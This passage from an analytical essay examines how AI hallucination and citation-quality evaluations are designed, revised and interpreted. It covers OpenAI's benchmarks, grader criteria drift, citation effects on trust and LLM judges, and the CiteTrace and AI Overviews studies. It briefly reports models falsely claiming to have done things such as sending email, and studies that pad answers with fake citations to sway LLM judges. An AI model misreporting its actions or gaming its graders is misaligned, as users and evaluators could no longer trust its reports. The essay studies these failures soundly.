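The selection may also favor the new model. OpenAI took the conversations from users of "prior models" but doesn't say how many came from each model. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI compares with Astra, the test concentrates on Sol's known failures. Astra would then have some advantage even if it were no more accurate overall, and its lower rate of repeating the flagged errors would be particularly hard to interpret.

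Answer length also affects the error rate. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance. A model can therefore lower the share of its answers that contain an error by writing less. OpenAI corrects HealthBench for a bias toward longer answers but describes no correction for length here. It also no longer reports the number of correct claims, which made the 2025 figures easier to judge.

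### A hallucination score that may not concern facts

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a results table with an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI doesn't define the benchmark or give scores for rival models. The table lists it under "Alignment", and the post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The two benchmark scores have almost exactly that ratio, so the benchmark probably measures how often a model makes claims such as "I've sent the email" when it cannot send email. If so, the 4.2% is not a rate of factual errors and can't be compared with the factual error rates in the GPT-5 card.

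OpenAI also changed the number. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the post. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% around the launch, then back to 4.2%, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of its other changes helped Anthropic's models, so the revisions didn't only improve Astra's results.

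Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of items in this benchmark. The difference between 4.2% and 2% is 11 answers on a test of 500 items and 110 on a test of 5,000, and chance is much more likely to explain a difference of 11. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, said that late changes to scores are common. He wants companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does something like this in Astra's system card, where a dated change log records, for example, that the company corrected the HealthBench scores after finding a misconfiguration.

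### Source reliability and the limits of silence

No measure in the table separately scores the reliability of cited sources. The closest measure in the GPT-5 card checks whether the model cites anything at all. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning for several kinds of deception, and the only kind on which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 was that it sometimes decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI added that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often a model fails to admit that its search tool is unavailable. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. Admitting this helps the user, but it doesn't show whether the model chooses good pages when search works.

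A factuality check can catch some bad sources indirectly, because a false claim fails the check whatever its source. But a grader that searches the web must also judge which pages are reliable. OpenAI knew of this problem from WebGPT, where it asked labellers for trustworthy references. That request was an instruction for a research project, not a release score that OpenAI later withdrew.

A company may run tests that it doesn't report, and OpenAI may well score sources internally. A card's headline findings are also a poor guide to the rest of it. The Astra card's seven headline findings didn't cover factual accuracy, but OpenAI still reported on hallucinations further down. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven headline findings from the GPT-6.2 card, and the lack of any about factual accuracy doesn't show that OpenAI has lost interest in it.

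### Good practice or a moving target

There are good reasons to replace a test. An error rate of 1.0% on FActScore with search leaves little room for a better model to show improvement, and a closed-book quiz poorly reflects the performance of a product that normally searches. OpenAI announced that it had retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. It also considers the original HealthBench nearly saturated, but reported it alongside the newer HealthBench Professional for completeness.

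It gave no such explanation in the hallucination section for leaving out SimpleQA. Saturation is an unlikely reason, since gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong in 2025, and Mythos Preview, the best model in Anthropic's comparison, answered only 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly in April 2026. A more plausible reason is that the test differs from ordinary use. OpenAI had also published unflattering results on the test before. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, an updated model did slightly worse than its predecessor, with accuracy down from 46% to 44% and hallucinations up from 49% to 52%.

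The Astra card therefore has three of the four signs of the suspected drift. OpenAI kept the word "hallucination", dropped a test on which its models did badly, and did not explain why. The fourth and decisive sign would be that the new measure demands less of an answer, and nothing published shows this. Its questions may well be harder. Without the grader's instructions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the criterion became easier or stricter.

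It is easier to establish that readers can't compare models across several releases. OpenAI usually tests a new model beside an older one, which measures the improvement between those two models, but the results often can't be combined. In May 2026, as Peters reported for The Verge, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. In August it announced that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*. These figures can't be multiplied to find the total improvement since GPT-5.3 Instant, because the first counts claims and the second counts responses. A relative reduction also doesn't show how high the error rate was to begin with. A 68% cut could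 take it from 50% to 16%, or from 5% to 1.6%.

It was defensible for OpenAI to change tests, but it should also have run SimpleQA once more, on Astra, so that the old and new results overlapped. That would have taken very little work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard page for each model that separates the developer's own results from those of third parties and shows how much their scores differ. Outsiders can provide some of the missing evidence by running public tests themselves, as Epoch AI did with SimpleQA Verified, but they can't rerun a test built from private ChatGPT conversations.

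## Experiments on how graders change their criteria

Researchers have used experiments with people and LLM judges to study how graders decide which answers to accept. Release documents don't show this, only which tests a company chose.

### When "all" becomes "most"

Graders often work out what they want only after seeing some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners who had built products with LLMs. The practitioners thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while marking outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as good or bad. The model had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then looks for automatic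 checks that agree with the user's marks.

Two of the nine graders had a criterion that the entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. Seeing how much the outputs varied led both to want a looser criterion, which required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. An output that listed "Nike", "Chicago" and "shoes" would have failed at first but passed under the looser criterion.

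Shankar and colleagues report that five participants reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit the model's behavior. The same five also wanted to add criteria when they noticed new kinds of faults, which would make grading stricter, so the study doesn't show that graders generally become more lenient. It's also unclear whether all five reinterpretations made the criteria easier to meet. Some participants were undecided about cases they hadn't foreseen, and one of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One such case was whether a model told to ignore hashtags could still list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike".

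EvalGen's design may have favored leniency. Participants could accept more outputs by just clicking "good", but to add a criterion they had to finish the round and start a new one. EvalGen also chose its automatic checks to match participants' marks, so a lenient reading of a criterion could be built into a check that ran on all 100 outputs. One participant resisted this leniency and twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier marks.

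Relaxing the rule may have been sensible. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a rubric after seeing which mistakes are common in a class. A teacher might do this because the question was badly worded or because the class did poorly, and the revised rubric could look the same in both cases.

People can also adjust their own verdicts. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for an LLM judge and compare its verdicts with their own. When participants graded answers one at a time, 37% of their changes were to make a definition more specific, and 18% were to switch to a different judge model. Many of the more specific criteria were probably harder to meet. For example, one participant added that an inclusive party invitation should use words such as "holiday" and "festive" instead of terms tied to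 one culture.

In some cases, however, participants changed their expected verdict to match the judge's, often after reading its explanation. One said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had, which may have been true. But researchers commonly cite agreement between people and an LLM judge as evidence that the judge is reliable, and agreement also rises when people defer to the judge.

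### Criteria written before and after

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people wrote before seeing any output from those they wrote afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users each worked through three requests in nutrition or mathematics, such as one for advice on losing weight. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes revising and adding to them while reading three LLM answers. Five LLMs did the same task.

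Graders added many of the later criteria in response to faults in the answers. Two dietitians made their criteria stricter in this way. One added that an answer should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling, after seeing an answer recommend diets that the dietitian considered potentially harmful. The other wanted answers to describe a cereal's sugar content as "high", not "likely high", if it was above 20% of the recommended daily value.

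Other new criteria described things the answers already did. After reading an answer that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before seeing any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

Adding criteria of this second kind can raise scores without making any single criterion easier. The invented peanut answer met two of the four items in its rubric and scored 50%. Suppose the graders read it and add two items requiring an answer to be short and to begin with the age. The answer already meets both, so its score rises to four out of six, or 67%, although it still omits eczema and whole nuts.

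The LLMs were particularly prone to this. After seeing the answers, they mostly wrote criteria that reflected what the answers contained, and they added none about missing or incorrect information. A developer who shows an LLM some answers and then asks it to revise a rubric therefore risks rewarding whatever those answers contain. Some training methods reduce this risk by deleting criteria that every answer meets.

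The study can't show whether people also dropped criteria. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions. The average afterwards was only 0.6, but that figure counts only new and revised criteria, so the original ones could still have applied. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the dietitians lowered their standards to suit chatbots that don't ask questions.

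### An idea that stayed the same

Graders can become more lenient even when their written criteria stay the same. One way to detect this is to slip the same item into two rounds of grading. Because the item hasn't changed, any consistent rise or fall in its score must come from the graders or the conditions they work in.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, every researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, and the researchers didn't know it would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities such as originality and clarity, which produced 7,938 ratings.

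The unchanged idea's average overall score rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The paper's title, which states that judgment drifts, is a stronger claim than this result supports.

Individual scores were much less stable than the average. Zhang and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means everyone gave the same score twice and a value close to 0 means a person's two scores were no more alike than two different people's. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise.

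Noise and drift are easy to confuse. Suppose three graders give an answer 4, 6 and 8. If they later give it 5, 7 and 9, all three have become more lenient, which is drift. If they give it 8, 4 and 6, each has changed their mind but the group is no more lenient, which is noise. The Duke study has good evidence of noise and only weak evidence of drift. The researchers who did the grading also gave each quality about the same weight in both rounds, so there is little sign that they had changed what they counted as a good idea.

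The unchanged idea mattered most when Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the AI's ideas. After the first round, they tuned an LLM evaluator to predict the human ratings, then used it to choose six ideas per person for the second round. The new selections scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which looks like progress. The correction subtracts the change in the unchanged idea:

corrected gain = change in the AI ideas − change in the unchanged idea

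This gives 0.29 − 0.44, or about −0.15, so the apparent gain disappears. But the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29, so the tuning may have worked after all. The study shows that a researcher without an unchanged item could have mistaken more lenient grading for better ideas, but it doesn't show that this happened.

The correction also assumes that graders' attitudes to all the ideas shift by the same amount. The published idea scored much higher than the AI ideas, and graders may have come to view one kind more favorably and not the other. Familiarity could also have raised the published idea's score. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues had 24 other people rate the same seven ideas twice. Scores rose by only 0.13 points on average, but the confidence interval reaches 0.51, so the test doesn't rule out familiarity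 either.

The method would be stronger with more unchanged items of varying quality. A company that tests chatbots every year could mix the same 50 old answers into each batch without telling its graders. If the average score of the old answers rose, the grading would have become more lenient, even if the written rubric had stayed the same.

### Do citations impress people whatever they support?

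A grader who gives credit for citations without opening them is checking only that a citation is present, which is the weakest demand on the list. If many graders do this, scores will rise as chatbots learn to add links, even if nobody changes the criteria.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 303 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were relevant search results, and for others they were taken from earlier participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

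Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that citations increase trust even when they are random. The remaining 0.13 points is about as large as chance alone could produce, and the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. There is stronger evidence that people noticed some of the difference between good and bad links while rarely examining them. They hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

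Some public rankings of chatbots depend on ordinary users' preferences, though trusting an answer isn't the same as grading it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a website where people asked two anonymous chatbots with web search a question and chose the better answer. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. A coefficient of zero means no association. If an answer leads by one standard unit on a feature with coefficient β, and the contest is otherwise even, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−β).

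| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The last two figures come from only about 800 conversations, in which an LLM checked the citations. They are also correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons. Answers that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack won slightly more often, and those that cited Wikipedia slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not current enough.

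Researchers judging scientific answers behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could look at the cited papers. It separates the number of citations from their diversity, which is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

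In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral-level training, the effects had the same direction but were larger, at 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. These graders also marked answers down by 10.1 points per standard deviation when the numbers in the text didn't match the reference list.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Miroyan and colleagues didn't separate the number of citations from the diversity of sources, so some of the apparent preference for more citations could be a preference for more sources. The graders also differed, and members of the public who want a quick answer may find a row of links reassuring, while a researcher may find it cluttered. The results of Hou and colleagues are correlations too, but they are a good reason not to assume that every human grader is swayed by citations.

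### LLM judges and bad references

LLM judges often can't open the sources an answer cites, so they have to judge those sources by how the citations look. The simplest test is to invent a source and see whether the score rises. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes doing this by having an LLM make up a plausible book for a given sentence, with an author, year, title and page number. Because the book doesn't exist, any credit a judge gives for it must be for how the citation looks.

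*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher test. A Llama model rewrites wrong answers to include one or two fake citations and academic jargon, and rewrites the correct answers to sound casual and hesitant. A judge that then prefers the wrong answer has made a serious mistake, but the test can't show how much the citations contributed, because the jargon or the changes to the correct answer could also have caused it.

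*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes two failed attempts to get higher scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini by filling answers with references. The first added real papers, documentation and tutorials from the same broad subject as the question. The second imitated GPT-4's answers and spread the references through the text in a formal academic style. The judge often lowered the score on the grounds that the citations were "unnecessary". These references were real but generic, so a fake source that seemed to fit the claim exactly might have worked better.

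Hou and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they damaged only the answer's reference list. Four open-weight LLM judges compared pairs of answers before and after the damage. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words in the titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the damaged answer. Swapping the web links between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it, and the effect was significant for just two of the four judges.

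The judges therefore react to references, but not in proportion to the harm. A swapped link takes the reader to the wrong paper, while a scrambled title may still lead to the right one. All four judges also penalized plausible but wrong past years more than impossible future ones. If they had been reasoning about whether the references were valid, they should have penalized the future years more.

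Citations can also affect how a model answers. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Both kinds of citation raised the models' hallucination rates, and fabricated citations attached to true claims raised them by 3 to 22 percentage points. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. These models were answering questions, not grading, so this is only a hint that an LLM judge might be vulnerable in the same way.

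### What happens when errors become rare

A psychology experiment suggests that graders may become stricter as models improve. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned about the change or offered money to be consistent. People widened other categories in the same way. As threatening faces became rare, they saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

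If graders judge errors the way people judged blue dots, they will find fault with better answers as bad ones become rarer. Suppose a model's answers contain 200 clearly unsupported claims and 100 borderline ones, and a grader flags only the 200. A better model makes only 50 clearly unsupported claims and the same 100 borderline ones, but the grader now also flags half of the borderline claims, for a total of 100. Clearly unsupported claims have fallen by three quarters, but flagged claims have fallen by only half. Progress would look slower than it was because the grader had become stricter, which is the opposite of the suspected drift.

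Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they made blue dots more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. Benchmark makers often choose questions because models get them wrong, so graders see many bad answers and might let borderline ones pass. A similar effect could explain why Shankar and colleagues' participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns. They may have seen the fault so often that it stopped seeming serious.

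But judging colored dots is very different from judging a chatbot's citations, and graders of AI answers usually have written criteria. In the Duke study, Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the ideas that came before the unchanged one made no significant difference to its score. This is a little evidence against the effect, but they didn't deliberately vary how many bad ideas people saw. A direct test would give two groups of graders the same borderline answers, surrounded by many errors for one group and by few for the other. An LLM judge that receives each answer in a separate prompt shouldn't show the effect, because it has no earlier answers to compare it with.

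### From one grader to a benchmark

These experiments follow individuals for between half an hour and a few weeks, and even over such short periods it is often unclear why people changed their criteria. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues had a comparison group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing any answers, and some people would probably have changed theirs just by thinking for longer.

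A benchmark differs from a single grader in ways that could slow any drift. Its makers usually write the criteria down, several people have to agree on them, and others can compare each new version with the old one. Using many graders also averages out the kind of noise found at Duke, but it doesn't remove a tendency that most of them share, such as becoming a little more lenient.

Writing a rubric can also make one person's drift permanent. A grader who relaxes "all" to "most" for an afternoon affects only that afternoon's marks. But if that grader then writes the rubric, everyone who uses it applies the relaxed rule, including people and LLM judges who never saw the answers that prompted it. The organizers of TREC's health track did something like this when they loosened their definition of "credible" in 2022, but one case isn't enough to tell how institutions usually behave.

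Rankings based on public votes have less protection because they have no rubric and no committee that could object, so whatever impresses voters becomes the standard. If voters prefer answers with irrelevant citations, those answers will rank higher, and developers who train models on the votes will pass the preference on to them.

Researchers could test benchmark makers much as they have tested graders. They could ask teams to write a rubric for the same task and randomly assign each team to see answers from a weak model, answers from a strong model or no answers at all. They would then score the same set of answers with every rubric. If scores were highest under the rubrics from teams that had seen the weak model's answers, that would be direct evidence that benchmark makers adapt their criteria to what models can do.

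## The same answers scored by different criteria, and the effect on measured progress

A score can rise because the answers got better or because the grading got easier, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers can separate the two by scoring the same answers under more than one criterion. Any difference in the results must then come from the criteria, because the answers haven't changed.

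### Ten models, two rankings

Seo and colleagues built CiteTrace, a dataset that allows this kind of comparison. They took 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten models from five companies, with web search on and no instructions about citations. They then tried to download every cited page and were left with 761,495 citations to grade. Of these, 30.6% distorted their source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source.

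The grader was an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. To test whether a cited page supported the answer, it compared the text around the citation with the page and chose one of five verdicts. A citation failed if the page didn't contain the claim or only discussed something related. It passed if the page supported the claim, supported only a weaker version of it, or even contradicted it.

To test suitability, the judge sorted each page by subject and by type of publisher. A matrix, or table of scores, then gave a mark from 1 to 5 for each combination, and a mark of 1 or 2 was a fail. These are four of its ten rows:

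| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A snack company's page about infant allergies would score 2 and fail, while its recipe page would score 3 and pass. Ten raters per subject, most of them specialists, scored the combinations independently, and every score in the matrix was less than two points from their consensus. A smaller matrix scored the purpose of the page against the kind of question. For example, a sales page scores 1 for a question that asks for a fact. Only 5.1% of citations failed this check.

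The ranking of the models depends heavily on which check a reader looks at:

| Model | Failed support | Rank | Unsuitable source | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 1 | 30.1% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 2 | 31.7% | 9 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 3 | 31.5% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 4 | 33.5% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 5 | 30.1% | 6 |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 34.1% | 6 | 30.0% | 5 |
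| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 7 | 24.8% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8 | 8.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 9 | 24.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 10 | 14.2% | 2 |

GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official bodies and 5% from blogs and social media. Claude Haiku took 13% from official bodies and 32% from blogs and social media. OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish a true figure from this table that ranks its own model first.

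Seo and colleagues don't report the share of each model's citations that passed both checks, but the failure rates set bounds on it. At least 57.6% of Claude Haiku's citations passed both, which would be the exact figure if none of its failures overlapped. At most 57.7% of GPT-5's did, and only if all its unsuitable citations also failed on support. Claude Haiku is therefore almost certainly ahead when a citation has to pass both checks.

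The choice of check also affects whether an upgrade looks like progress. Perplexity's reasoning model failed the support check about half as often as its standard model, but it chose unsuitable sources slightly more often. Across all ten models, 96% of the variation in suitability was between companies, not between models from the same company. This suggests that the search system mostly determines which sources appear, so evaluators comparing language models may have some reason to leave source quality out.

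### How far the failures overlap

0.42% of citations failed all three checks, which is the rate expected if the failures were independent (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271). Seo and colleagues conclude that the checks measure separate things.

Failures on support and suitability alone fit the pattern of independence less closely. If they were independent, they would coincide in 8.3% of citations, but the published shares imply about 6.6%. Roughly 33% of the citations to suitable sources failed on support, compared with 24% of the citations to unsuitable ones. Differences between models probably explain this, because the OpenAI and xAI models chose suitable sources more often than the others but also failed on support more often. An evaluator can't infer one score from the other. About half of all citations passed both checks.

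The pass mark matters as much as the choice of check. A third of the citations scored exactly 3 for suitability, the score a news article about medicine would get. If Seo and colleagues had required a 4 instead of a 3, 39.5% of citations would have counted as coming from suitable sources, down from 72.9%. That 33-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. Requiring full support would have lowered the pass rate on the support check by less, from 69.4% to 61.2%.

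### Where CiteTrace can mislead

The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on samples of 200 items per task, but one of the paper's examples shows how the judge can go wrong. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labeled the claim fabricated, and the researchers confirmed this by searching the page for phrases such as "99.4%". But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of about 0.6%, so GPT-5's figure is right. A grader who allowed simple arithmetic would have passed the citation. One example doesn't show how many of GPT-5's other failures are of this kind.

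The researchers also had to extract the text differently for different companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which could include a claim that the link was never meant to support. Anthropic's and Google's systems marked the relevant passages themselves. This difference may have hurt GPT-5's results, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because Google's models failed on support more than twice as often as Anthropic's.

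The data are missing 36.8% of the original citations because the researchers couldn't download the pages. Forums and blogs often blocked their software, so Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds. But about a quarter of the missing citations were PDFs and similar files, and many PDFs come from official bodies and researchers. Leaving those out makes the models' sources look worse, so the true rate of unsuitable sources could be higher or lower than 27.1%.

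Publisher type is also only a rough proxy for reliability, and the matrix uses the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. If a chatbot answered a medical question by citing a personal blog about family life, the judge might classify the blog as everyday life, where blogs score 4.

Despite these limits, CiteTrace shows differences that a test of the answers alone would miss. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, most of which didn't contain the claims they were cited for.

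### Support from a credible page

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, combined the two demands by measuring how many of an answer's claims were supported by a credible page. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as someone who believed it. They judged credibility mainly by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news and information websites.

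| Assistant | Cited sources rated credible | Claims with support from any cited page | Claims with support from a credible page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

GPT-5 scores higher than the older GPT-4o when any page counts as support, but lower when only credible pages count, though the margins of error overlap in both comparisons. The judge assessed support separately for each group of pages, so the difference between the last two columns is not the share of claims that rest on weak sources. On health claims, Qwen Chat scored higher for credible support than for support of any kind, which would be impossible if the judge had been consistent.

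GPT-5 had the least credible sources in Vykopal and colleagues' study but the most suitable ones in CiteTrace. The studies asked different kinds of questions, and Vykopal and colleagues rated individual websites, whereas CiteTrace rated types of publisher. The amount of reasoning may also matter. Vykopal and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website, which switched GPT-5 into its "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of the rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Because ChatGPT chose when to switch, the questions in the two groups may have differed too. Whether GPT-5 is judged to cite good sources could therefore depend on the questions, the rating system and the mode.

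A grader could also ask whether a person or an AI wrote the cited page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of the distinct sources the chatbots cited. That figure depends on Pangram's accuracy, and Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-written text isn't always poor. Still, AI-written sources make a support check less reassuring, because a citation would pass even if one chatbot invented the claim, a website published it and another chatbot cited that website.

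People can create the same problem without AI. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post about a hot dog eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first on a list of tech journalists who excelled at it. A day later, Google's AI Overview named him first and cited his victory. A grader who checked only whether a source supported the answer would have passed it. Google said most such examples came from searches that people wouldn't do.

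### More often correct, less often supported

Germain's experiment appeared in a New York Times article of April 2026, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The article mainly covered a test of AI Overviews that Oumi carried out at the Times's request. Oumi ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions as Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the more complex answers, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

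Correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of them without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the share of correct overviews by the share of those with full support gives the share that met both criteria:

- October: 0.85 × 0.63 = 53.6%
- February: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40.0%

Oumi calls such overviews "trustworthy" and gives a similar figure, 39%, for February. AI Overviews improved by 6 points on correctness alone but got worse by almost 14 points on correctness and support together.

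The two criteria also cover different amounts of text. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, whatever else it contains. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. The support check applies to every claim. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, more of them would contain at least one unsupported claim, even if each claim were as well supported as Gemini 2's. Oumi reports that the links supported 67% of individual claims with Gemini 3, but gives no equivalent figure for Gemini 2.

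Oumi also checked each claim against only part of the cited page. Links in AI Overviews often lead to a particular passage, and Oumi's judge was given that passage along with the page's title and address. A claim could therefore fail even if the next paragraph on the page confirmed it. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on the page. If Google had started linking to shorter passages by February, the support score would have fallen even if the pages were just as good.

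Some of the answers were wrong by any standard. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although it opened in 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though Google linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

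### Google's objections and Oumi's interests

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Oumi, Google preferred SimpleQA Verified, a shorter, corrected version of the test made by Google's own researchers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about 3 points, and left readers to decide whether it should have used Google's dataset to test a Google product.

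Errors in SimpleQA may have slightly affected the accuracy figures, but they probably don't explain the changes between October and February, since Oumi used the same questions both times. They are even less likely to explain the fall in support, which depends on what the linked passages contain.

Google's point about realism is a better objection to the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The article based this figure on more than 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about one in ten. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and The Decoder points out that its makers designed it for models without internet access.

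Overviews are also much less common than the estimate assumes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending US searches. At that rate, a 9% error rate would produce about 7 million wrong answers an hour, not about 51 million. Trending searches aren't typical either, so both figures are rough.

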